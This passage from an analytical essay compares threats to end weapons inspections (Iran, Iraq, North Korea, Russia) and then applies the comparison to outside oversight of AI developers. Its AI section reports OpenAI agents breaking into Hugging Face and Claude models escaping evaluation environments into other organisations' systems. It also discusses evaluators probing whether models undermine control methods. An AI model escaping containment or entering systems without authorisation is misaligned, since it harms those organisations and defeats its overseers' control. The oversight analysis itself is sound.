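Iran says that the attacks ended the inspections. Najafi told the Board in September that air strikes had made safe access "materially impossible" and that Iran had not stopped or suspended its safeguards obligations. In November he told the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV.

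Iranian officials also fear what inspectors might reveal. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Выход из ДНЯО вынесен на обсуждение парламента Ирана* reports that the MP Mojtaba Zonnoor compared inspectors to spotters who find targets for air strikes. In November, Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency had to keep what it learned confidential.

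The Western governments reply that the duty to admit inspectors never lapsed. Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, Corinne Kitsell, said in November 2025 that the Board was asking only for what Iran was already obliged to provide. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). According to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an otherwise hostile Iranian report, the E3 and the United States added in November that Grossi had said no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites.

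The Western legal case is stronger because Iran had stayed in the NPT, so its safeguards agreement still applied. Najafi's claim that Iran suspended nothing is also hard to reconcile with a law that ordered the government to suspend cooperation. General treaty law temporarily excuses a state from carrying out a treaty if the destruction of something indispensable makes that impossible. A collapsed enrichment hall might qualify, but it would not prevent Iran from reporting on its uranium.

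Some inspections also remained possible despite the war. The IAEA inspected the Bushehr power reactor from 12 to 15 September 2026, days after the referral, although projectiles had landed near the plant at least three times that year, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, and Iran has little to hide there.

Iran's argument about targets is better than its argument about impossibility. If Iran reported where its uranium was, the IAEA's member states would find out too, and one of them was openly threatening to bomb Iranian nuclear sites. The Western governments have no good answer to this, because even if the IAEA promises confidentiality, it cannot promise that nobody will attack.

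Iran was bargaining as well. Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which would make no sense if verification were physically impossible. Other Iranian statements asked for different things:

| Source of the condition | What had to happen before inspectors returned |
|---|---|
| Parliament's law, June 2025 | Respect for Iran's sovereignty, safety for its sites and scientists, and enrichment at home |
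| President Pezeshkian, 24 September 2026 | A broader diplomatic agreement |
| Iran's message to the IAEA, in the agency's report of 13 November | An end to the "root causes", above all Trump's threats of attack |
| Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi, mid-November | A permanent end to the war, and Iran's conditions met |
| Nuclear chief Mohammad Eslami, 29 November | Condemnation of the attacks by the IAEA |

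Gharibabadi's conditions come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* and Eslami's from Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a blog post that quotes him at length. The IAEA could meet Eslami's condition quickly, but only the United States and Israel could meet Gharibabadi's. A counterpart seeking the inspectors' return would not know which official to satisfy or how much to concede. In its November report, the IAEA instead suggested "technical and gradual measures", which would avoid settling everything at once.

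The attacks therefore explain why access ended, and bargaining helps to explain why it did not resume. Both explanations could hold whether or not Iran is hiding a weapons programme. If every government with such a programme would shut out inspectors after being bombed, and four out of five governments without one would too, a counterpart that began with a suspicion of 20 percent should raise it only to about 24 percent. The same refusal in peacetime would be much stronger evidence of a hidden programme.

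But without inspectors, the suspicion cannot ease either. Israeli intelligence claims that Iran moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, examined six years of satellite images and found the most road activity there in 2026, but could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to rebuild its damaged plants. An inspector could probably determine in a day what is inside the mountain, which Trump has threatened for months to bomb.

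### Ten bills and no notice

Iran's other threat, to leave the NPT, is still pending. At the end of March 2026, while the war kept parliament from meeting, the lawmaker Malek Shariati announced a top-urgency bill to take Iran out of the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal, and support a new nuclear partnership with friendly countries. By the autumn, members had registered at least ten such bills, although Zonnoor counted nine. Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, the sponsor of one, said his had been ready for more than a year. After the Board's referral, a bill of his was waiting for the speaker, Qalibaf, to allow a debate, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*.

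Sponsors risk almost nothing by registering a bill, so even ten bills are weak evidence of what Iran will do. On 23 November 2026 the chairman of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would pass a withdrawal law as soon as the state decided to leave the NPT, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. He was offering to follow the leadership, whereas the 2020 law had constrained the president. Azizi's promise would speed up a withdrawal, but it does not make staying in the treaty any harder.

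Pressure from the clergy might make Iran's threat to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty more credible. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that appoints the Supreme Leader and can formally dismiss him, called examining withdrawal an unavoidable necessity. If any audience in Iran can punish the leader for backing down, it is this one. But the Assembly also told officials to follow the guidance of the new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, which leaves him free to do nothing. The Insider's *Совет экспертов Ирана заявил о рассмотрении выхода из Договора о нераспространении*, citing the New York Times, reported that the leadership was discussing its nuclear doctrine but had made no new decision, and that Pezeshkian still supported a peaceful doctrine.

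Iran's threat to leave the treaty has probably become more believable since September 2025. Iran then still had UN sanctions relief and a chance of avoiding another war. It has since lost both while staying in the treaty, so *c* in the earlier notation has fallen. Lawmakers ask what membership is for if it does not protect Iran's nuclear sites, and staying does not seem to have made the country much safer.

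The other side's loss, *L*, has fallen too. If Iran left the NPT, the IAEA would lose its visits to Bushehr and its legal claim to inspect everything else, but it has not been able to enforce that claim since June 2025. The damage to the treaty would be greater, because Iran would be the second country to leave it, after North Korea. Governments that care about this might make a concession to prevent a withdrawal, but none has done so publicly. Iran's threat did not prevent the sanctions of 2025 or the referral of 2026.

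Iran has at least avoided some risks by not giving formal notice that it will leave the NPT. Notice would start a three-month notice period and give Israel and the United States another argument for attacking before it ended. It would also embarrass Russia, whose veto protects Iran in the Security Council. The Kremlin called the NPT a cornerstone of global security in November and said it did not want Iran to leave, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. In late November 2026, Iran was still a member and its bombed sites were still closed to inspectors.

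## What the arms control cases share and where they differ

The table below lists eleven deadline threats that five governments made between 1993 and 2025. It leaves out suspensions without a deadline, such as Iraq's on 31 October 1998, and deadlines that the inspecting side set, such as the European one for restoring sanctions on Iran.

| Threat | Who set the date | Demand | Automatic or a choice | Reversible? | On the date | A year later |
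|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993: leave the NPT | North Korea, by giving the treaty's three months' notice | No special inspection, no Team Spirit, no American "nuclear threats" | Automatic unless North Korea stopped it | Hardly | Suspended a day early | Still a member, but the evidence in the reactor fuel was gone and war looked possible |
| Iraq, 1995: stop cooperating with UNSCOM | Iraq, which chose the date of an UNSCOM report | Progress toward ending sanctions | Choice | Yes | Not carried out; repeated in July, dropped in August | Sanctions and inspections both continued |
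| Iraq, 1997: expel UNSCOM's American staff | Iraq, reportedly with a week's warning | No Americans, no U-2 flights | Choice | Yes | Carried out about a week late, reversed after seven days | All UNSCOM work halted, air strikes narrowly averted |
| Iraq, January 1998: implied halt to inspections | Iraq, reportedly six months ahead | An end to sanctions | Choice | Yes | Disarmament work stopped in early August | UNSCOM gone, after four days of bombing |
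| Russia, 2007: suspend the CFE Treaty | Russia, using the treaty's 150 days for withdrawal | Adapted treaty in force, no flank limits | Automatic unless Putin revoked his decree | Yes | Carried out | Still suspended, after a war in Georgia |
| United States, 2020: leave Open Skies | United States, by giving six months' notice | Russia's "full compliance" | Automatic unless Washington stopped it | Hardly | Carried out | Washington had declined to return and Russia was about to leave |
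| Russia, 2020: begin leaving Open Skies | Russia, ten days ahead | Written guarantees on flight data and American bases | Choice | Only until the exit took effect | Europeans refused; Russia began the procedures two weeks later | Out of the treaty |
| Iran, 2020: end the additional inspections | Parliament, by law | Banking links and oil sales | Automatic in law, though Khamenei could overrule it | Access yes, lost records no | Carried out, but cameras kept recording | Inspections not restored, recordings unseen |
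| Iran, 2021: erase the recordings | Iran, to match its three-month arrangement with the IAEA | Sanctions lifted | Choice | No | Postponed | Recordings unseen, cameras about to go |
| Iran, 2025: end the Cairo agreement | Britain, France and Germany, through snapback | No return of UN sanctions | Choice | Yes | Carried out in stages | Bombed sites still closed, Iran referred to the Security Council |
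| Iran, 2025: leave the NPT | The same three governments | No return of UN sanctions | Choice | Hardly | Disavowed two days earlier | Still a member, with at least ten withdrawal bills registered |

The governments carried out seven of the eleven threats, counting Iran's partial cut in February 2021. None got everything it demanded by its deadline. North Korea came closest, with security assurances and a private promise that the Americans would stop using the words "special inspection". Russia got a better offer from NATO in the autumn of 2007. After the August halt, the Security Council offered Iraq a review of its disarmament.

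Three of the four threats set to take effect automatically did so at least in part, compared with four of the seven that needed a fresh decision. This difference means very little, because the automatic threats would have the lower rate if Putin had revoked his decree in 2007.

### Five conditions

A threat should work better when the counterpart can tolerate the demand. No counterpart in the table met a demand it could not tolerate, but that finding is nearly circular, since a refusal is the usual evidence that a demand was too high. A fairer test uses only what people could know beforehand, such as whether the counterpart had the power to grant the demand and how many others had to agree. Iran's 2020 law was aimed at governments that had not imposed the most damaging sanctions. Russia needed dozens of parliaments to ratify a treaty within five months. Iraq wanted the Council to lift sanctions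 that the United States could keep in place with its veto.

By this test, North Korea's request for assurances required little of the other side, and it worked. Russia's demand for written guarantees in December 2020 also required little, but the Europeans had ten days to accept the text and refused. Iraq's objection to American inspectors is harder to classify. UNSCOM could have found other staff, but an inspected government would then have chosen its inspectors by nationality. In 2025 a short extension would have required little of the Europeans, but they could not grant one without American consent. Demanding little therefore looks close to necessary for success, though it is plainly not sufficient.

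Governments carried out all five threats of partial, reversible cuts to cooperation (Iraq in 1997 and 1998, the CFE suspension, Iran's law and the Cairo agreement). Of the five threats to leave a treaty or destroy records, they carried out only the two Open Skies exits. Iraq's 1995 threat fits neither group because it covered all cooperation but would have been easy to reverse.

The earlier arithmetic predicts this. A mild cut has a low *c*, which makes the threat believable, but also a low *L*, so the counterpart can tolerate it. Only North Korea's threat to leave the NPT altogether won a signed concession before its deadline. A cut that is legally reversible may still last. Russia never resumed CFE inspections, and Iran has not restored the additional inspections it ended in 2021. Iraq did let inspectors back in, but under threat of American air strikes.

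Interim arrangements softened or prevented the break in three cases: North Korea's, and Iran's in 2020 and 2021. In all three, inspectors had lost valuable evidence or access to it within a year. That is a weak argument against the arrangements, because inspectors would probably have lost more without them. The arrangements' own effect is also hard to judge, because governments sign them when neither side wants a rupture. Kofi Annan's memorandum with Iraq in February 1998 saved face for both sides and lasted less than six months. In 2007 Russia turned down a package that could have served the same purpose.

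Threats to end inspections can fail even when the counterpart has few other sources of information. Nobody outside could count Iraq's old munitions or measure Iran's uranium, whereas NATO had satellites and other information exchanges to fall back on in 2007. Yet NATO improved its offer to Russia, while the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998 even though this meant losing the inspectors. A government that lacks information may make concessions to get it, or it may assume the worst and act on that. The outcome probably depends on how much information the threatened act would remove. By September 2025 inspectors had already lost access to the bombed Iranian sites, so the end of the Cairo agreement took away only a promise of access.

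The United States was under little suspicion of cheating in 2020, and the same was roughly true of Russia in 2007 and 2020. Washington accused Russia of breaking treaties, but nobody thought it was hiding an army. Neither country got what it demanded, and none of their threats led to an attack. Among the governments suspected of cheating, Iraq was bombed a month after it last backed down, and North Korea came close to war. Iran was attacked twice, though nothing shows that its inspection threats caused the attacks.

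These cases do not show that a clean record protects a government that makes a threat. The two governments under low suspicion were also the two largest nuclear powers, and nobody was going to attack either of them over an observation flight. The earlier Bayes example suggests that a threat would be safest for a small state with a clean record, but the table contains no such state, so that prediction remains untested.

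### Threats to leave international organisations

Larger samples exist for a related threat, that of leaving an international organisation. For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and organisations' records for exits since 1914. They found 488 across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions imposed by other members. The other 387 were withdrawals, which averaged between three and four a year up to 2022, with no rise in recent years.

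By some calculations, they write, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. The governments in the table failed to carry out only four of eleven. Part of the difference probably comes from the stage at which counting starts. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, describes exit as a process that can run from a threat through an announcement and a waiting period to departure and possibly return. Many withdrawal threats never get past a speech, but several of those in the table had already become a formal notice, a decree or a law. Iran's unpassed bills for leaving the NPT are more like the threats that make up the 90 percent.

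A second team, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, studied 73 regional bodies, such as the European Union, between 1945 and 2022. In *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, they count more than 120 withdrawal threats and more than 50 exits. These totals don't show how often governments carry out their threats, because a state can leave without threatening to first. The number of exits is about 40 percent of the number of threats, but if only a tenth of the 120 threats had led to an exit, about 38 of the 50 exits would have come without a threat.

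The best match for a successful deadline threat is the United States' 2018 announcement that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount, the United States then negotiated lower costs for itself, particularly in comparison with China, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The other members could grant the demand and had enough time to do so. President Trump's threat to leave NATO the same year is a less certain success. Allies sped up their military spending afterwards, but they had agreed on the spending target in 2014.

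A member that leaves an international organisation takes away its money, votes and expertise, but the remaining members may agree more easily without it. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) find in a series of case studies that regional organisations often come out of such crises with stronger institutions. Inspections don't benefit in this way, because the remaining members of a treaty cannot inspect a country that has shut them out. Threatening to end inspections also makes others wonder what a government is hiding, unlike threatening to leave a postal union.

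Rejoining an organization is also easier than resuming inspections. About half of the states that withdraw eventually rejoin. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. A member that rejoins can vote as it did before, whereas nuclear inspectors who return after three years have a three-year gap in their records. The European treaties fall in between, because returning inspectors can count tanks again but won't know where each one was in the meantime.

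The exit data are also relevant to the fear of precedent that made the United States willing to bargain with North Korea in 1993. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one state's departure does not usually prompt others to leave, but a powerful state's departure can. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. Russia followed the United States out of Open Skies, while no state had followed North Korea out of the NPT by late 2026. The United States may have overestimated the danger, although in 1993 NPT members had not yet decided whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or only for a fixed period.

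*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that states that withdraw from international organisations tend to get worse political-risk ratings and lose investor confidence. They are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council, and other states become less willing to sign treaties with them. Material losses were limited on average in the economic organisations where the two scholars measured them.

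Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, studies withdrawals from treaties rather than organisations. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties a total of 74,255 times and left unilaterally only 572 times. Schmidt takes the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave and compares how treaty members and non-members dealt with that state before and after. Members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while non-members showed no similar change. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Withdrawals are public, so if the damage came only from learning that a state was unreliable, non-members should have reacted too. Schmidt concludes that it comes from experiencing the broken commitment first-hand.

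These penalties are part of *c*, but they must have been a small part for most of the governments in the table. Iraq under a UN embargo had few investors to frighten, and it was risking air strikes. The penalty should have mattered more to the United States, which had many allies among the other Open Skies members, but it still left the treaty in 2020.

### Threats backed by force

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Schelling called such threats compellent, as opposed to deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 percent.

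If inspection threats worked as often as military ones, the chance that all eleven in the table would fall short of full compliance would be about 0.3 percent. But this assumes that Iran's four threats were independent of one another. If each of the five governments is counted only once, the chance rises to about 7 percent. Inspection threats therefore probably work less often than military ones, but the evidence is weaker than eleven independent failures would be.

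There is good reason to expect threats to end inspections to do worse. When inspections come up in Sechser's data, the inspecting side is usually the one making threats, because accepting weapons inspectors is one of the policy changes a challenger might demand. That side can threaten to bomb, while an inspected government can threaten only to withhold information, which does harm slowly.

The cases in the table can also be grouped by whether the threat was meant to compel or to deter, which splits them differently than the five conditions do. Iraq, and Iran in 2020 and 2021, tried to compel governments to lift sanctions already in force. North Korea tried to deter an inspection that had not happened yet, and Iran in 2025 tried to deter the return of sanctions. Scholars generally think it is harder to compel than to deter. North Korea's relative success fits that view, but Iran's two failures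 in 2025 do not.

In Sechser's data, threats succeeded half the time (81 of 162) when the challenger also mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, but only 12.5 percent of the time (6 of 48) when it did not. Democracies, whose leaders are supposed to face greater penalties for bluffing, did no better than other states (40.0 percent against 42.1 percent). These results seem to favour visible preparations over public promises. However, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation that catalogues American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970 from more than 124,000 archival documents, casts doubt on both tied-hands and sunk-cost theories.

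Stronger challengers did worse in Sechser's sample. Those that outspent their target on arms succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the others. Sechser has argued elsewhere that giving in to a powerful state is riskier for a target's reputation than giving in to a weak one. Another possibility is that weak states make threats only when they expect to win. Comparing success rates cannot show which explanation is right.

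Explicit deadlines were rare in these episodes, so Sechser's figures provide little evidence about the effect of setting one. A book by Tim Sweijs examines 87 military ultimata from 1920 to 2020, all with deadlines. HCSS, the Hague research institute where he works, reports that targets complied in almost half of them. That is slightly above Sechser's rate, but the definitions differ, so the difference cannot be attributed to the deadlines.

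In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) found that war broke out in 8 of 62 crises in which someone issued an ultimatum with a deadline (13 percent) and in 49 of 344 without one (14 percent). They still found no clear difference after controlling for the issue at stake, the involvement of major powers and several other factors, though they caution that the data cannot rule one out.

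The explanation starts from the fact that governments choose how to bargain. Suppose a state does not know whether its opponent would settle for 30 percent of a disputed prize or would fight for anything less than 60. However long they talk, an opponent who would accept 30 can imitate one who needs 60, so a state that wants peace with both types must offer them the same terms. It must either offer 60 and avoid war, or offer 30 and fight if the opponent needs 60. It faces the same choice when it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If states choose sensibly, ultimatums and long negotiations should end in war equally often, even if forcing a deadline on a randomly chosen crisis would make that crisis worse.

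In the model, bargaining tactics do not change what each side would get from a war. That assumption fails in disputes over inspections, because a government that shuts out inspectors can move its uranium before an attack. Carrying out the threat may thus make a later attack less effective and give the other side a reason to attack early. The lack of a difference in ordinary crises therefore offers little reassurance about deadlines for ending inspections.

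### Successes nobody hears about, and threats nobody makes

The eleven cases are few, and they are not independent. Even if they were, the observed execution rate of 64 percent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 89 percent. Iran, Iraq and Russia made nine of the threats, and two of Iran's had the same date and demand. Counterparts also remembered earlier rounds. When Iraq made its threats in 1998, for example, the Security Council had already seen it back down.

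The missing cases are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to publish a threat that worked in private. The American note-taker's account of Robert Gallucci's private promise to the North Koreans in June 1993, for example, came out fifteen years later. Suppose 100 governments privately threaten to end inspections. 50 get what they want at once, and the other 50 go public, of which 5 succeed. Historians would find only the 50 public threats and calculate a success rate of 10 percent, when the true rate would be 55 percent.

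Public deadline threats may also look bad because governments save them for hard disputes. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, find that states often leave only after debate, votes and backroom deals have failed. In the invented figures below, a deadline helps in both easy and hard disputes but appears to do great harm overall:

| | Successes with a deadline | Successes without one |
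|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 7 of 10 (70%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Hard disputes | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All disputes | 25 of 100 (25%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 governments want a concession, and 20 of them could get one by threatening. If they can roughly judge their chances, perhaps 30 make the threat, including 15 of the 20. Half of the threats made would then succeed, but a government that copied them without their judgement would have only a 20 percent chance. Governments that make threats also claim credit for concessions that were coming anyway, which may have happened with NATO's spending.

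The sample of inspection threats is probably biased more toward failure than toward success, because all eleven threats were public and many became famous because they went wrong. But nobody knows how many threats were made privately, so it would be rash to assume that many of those succeeded.

Another difficulty is that whether a threat succeeded depends on the motive behind it. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies of deterrence partly because researchers struggle to infer what a would-be challenger intended. Sechser includes even insincere threats in his data, since their insincerity often becomes obvious only in hindsight and the target had to respond without knowing. This is the right rule for studying credibility, but it makes success rates hard to interpret. If the United States wanted to leave Open Skies in 2020, its threat did not fail when Russia refused to comply.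 Russia may also have wanted to leave the two treaties over which it made threats. Excluding those three threats leaves eight, of which governments carried out four.

Later evidence can also change how a case looks. Anyone compiling the table in 1999 would probably have described Iraq as protecting an arsenal, but Iraq had already destroyed it. Iran's entries may need similar correction, because nobody outside the country yet knows what it has done with its uranium since June 2025.

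## AI arrangements in force: who could refuse access, and at what cost

In late 2026, most outside checks on AI developers depend on the companies' consent. A company that turns away an evaluator usually breaks only a promise, whereas Iraq violated Security Council resolutions when it turned inspectors away in 1998. The main exception is in the European Union, where the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

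### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists four layers of checks. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to test that monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

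Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the text does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace one whose findings it dislikes.

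On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also said they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance, wording that lets a company miss the date without breaking its commitment if it tried to meet it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still described the Accord as nonbinding.

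The Accord's deadlines mark when checking should start, not when it would stop, as in the arms control cases, and nobody is threatening anything. A signatory that misses one breaks no law, and it could abandon the Accord without giving notice. It would risk bad publicity and give Congress a reason to legislate, but these risks depend on what the other signatories do. Reporters will ask questions if only one company out of six has no auditor in January, but if five have none, the company that has one will seem unusually diligent.

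In 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary safety pledges from AI companies, including one to carry out internal and external security testing. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their pledges. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some explicitly said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment is not the same as refusing to keep a pledge, and the companies may well have continued testing. But a company has little need to threaten to end a pledge if it can quietly let it lapse.

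### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised more than the Accord requires. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.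 Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, and evaluators in that tier need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. An evaluator in that position has some reason not to annoy the company.

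OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and models saved at different stages of training. OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs.

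NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team speaks to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. States can also turn down individual inspectors, but the IAEA can take repeated refusals to its Board. The assessors have no comparable body to turn to, though they can complain in public.

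A company can also limit an investigation by keeping it short. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. The researchers had initially two days on site and eventually six, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

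Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine the methods people use to control them. Their best protection is the right to say what they could not see. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let the team explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

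Readers of such a report would know that OpenAI had withheld something, much as the IAEA can tell its Board that it cannot verify a state's declarations, but they would have trouble working out why. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Suppose that every company with a dangerous secret would withhold a certain file, and that nine out of ten companies without one would also withhold it to protect a commercial advantage. A reader who initially sees a 20 percent chance that a company has a dangerous secret should raise that estimate only to about 22 percent after learning that it has withheld the file.

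Apollo's access will also expire after four months unless OpenAI renews it. OpenAI can decline to do so without breaking its agreement, so it will have the kind of leverage that a treaty member has as an expiry date approaches.

OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase and says the pilot supports its commitments under the Accord. thezvi welcomes the choice of credible partners, since nobody forced OpenAI to act, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because employees can usually talk to colleagues without the company choosing which ones. OpenAI was able to offer less than its chief executive had promised, and the immediate consequence was some critical press coverage.

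### Government testers and the European Commission

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test advanced models by agreement with the companies. Neither has the legal power to make a company hand over a model. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring. Refusing a government would probably hurt a company more than refusing METR, because governments buy AI systems and can regulate them, but refusal carries no fixed penalty.

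Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, when the information a company has supplied is not enough to judge whether it is complying. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate risks large enough to affect the whole Union. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its request must give reasons, set a deadline for access and state the fines for failing to provide it.

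The maximum fine for refusing access is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision on fines has applied since August 2026. A company might prefer to pay if it feared that an evaluation would keep an important model off the market for months. But refusing may have consequences beyond the fine, because the Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

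| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who can end it, and with what notice | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each signatory, to an auditor it chooses | The company, with no enforceable notice | Bad publicity, pressure for a law |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; any notice is a matter for the two parties | A broken pledge, public criticism from METR |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI, on different terms for each assessor | OpenAI; Apollo's access expires after four months anyway | A broken pledge, a published account of what was missing |
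| British and American government testing | The company | The company; any notice is a matter for the two parties | Worse relations with a government |
| EU AI Act | The company, which must comply with a request | The Commission, by dropping its request | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, possibly the European market |

If a company backs out of a pledge, a government that objects must first find a way to punish it, and passing a law for the purpose can take years. The Commission, by contrast, can already fine a company that refuses to cooperate. The company can challenge the fine in court, but it cannot claim that cooperation was optional.

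A law also makes a deadline threat harder to use, because the Commission sets the date. The closest a company could come is to threaten to stop offering its models in Europe, which would take it largely outside the Act, much as leaving the NPT ends a state's safeguards agreement. Such a threat would be more believable from a company with few European customers, though Europe would also lose less if that company left.

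The pledges go further than the law in one respect. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, whereas OpenAI's assessors are also supposed to examine models during training and internal use, before release.

### A halt with no demand

In July 2026 Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. The halt temporarily reduced outside checking, but it was not a deadline threat, because Anthropic demanded nothing in return for resuming the evaluations. The evaluations had become dangerous. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

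The company's sudden halt to outside tests was weak evidence of concealment, because a company with nothing to hide would also have wanted to stop them until it could keep its models contained. The halt might still seem suspicious to anyone who remembers the inspections in Iraq.

A company could make a real deadline threat in private, such as by telling an evaluator that the evaluator's access will end on Friday unless it accepts new rules on publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Bargaining hard over the terms of access is different from threatening to end it, but outsiders learned of these disputes only through unnamed sources, so private threats may be as hard to count here as in arms control.

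An evaluator could make concessions on publication rules, but it could do little about a company's larger problems. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Threatening to end evaluators' access would be unlikely to get such a lawsuit dropped, and it would give the state's lawyers more evidence.

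### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, but neither has accepted any checks by the other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

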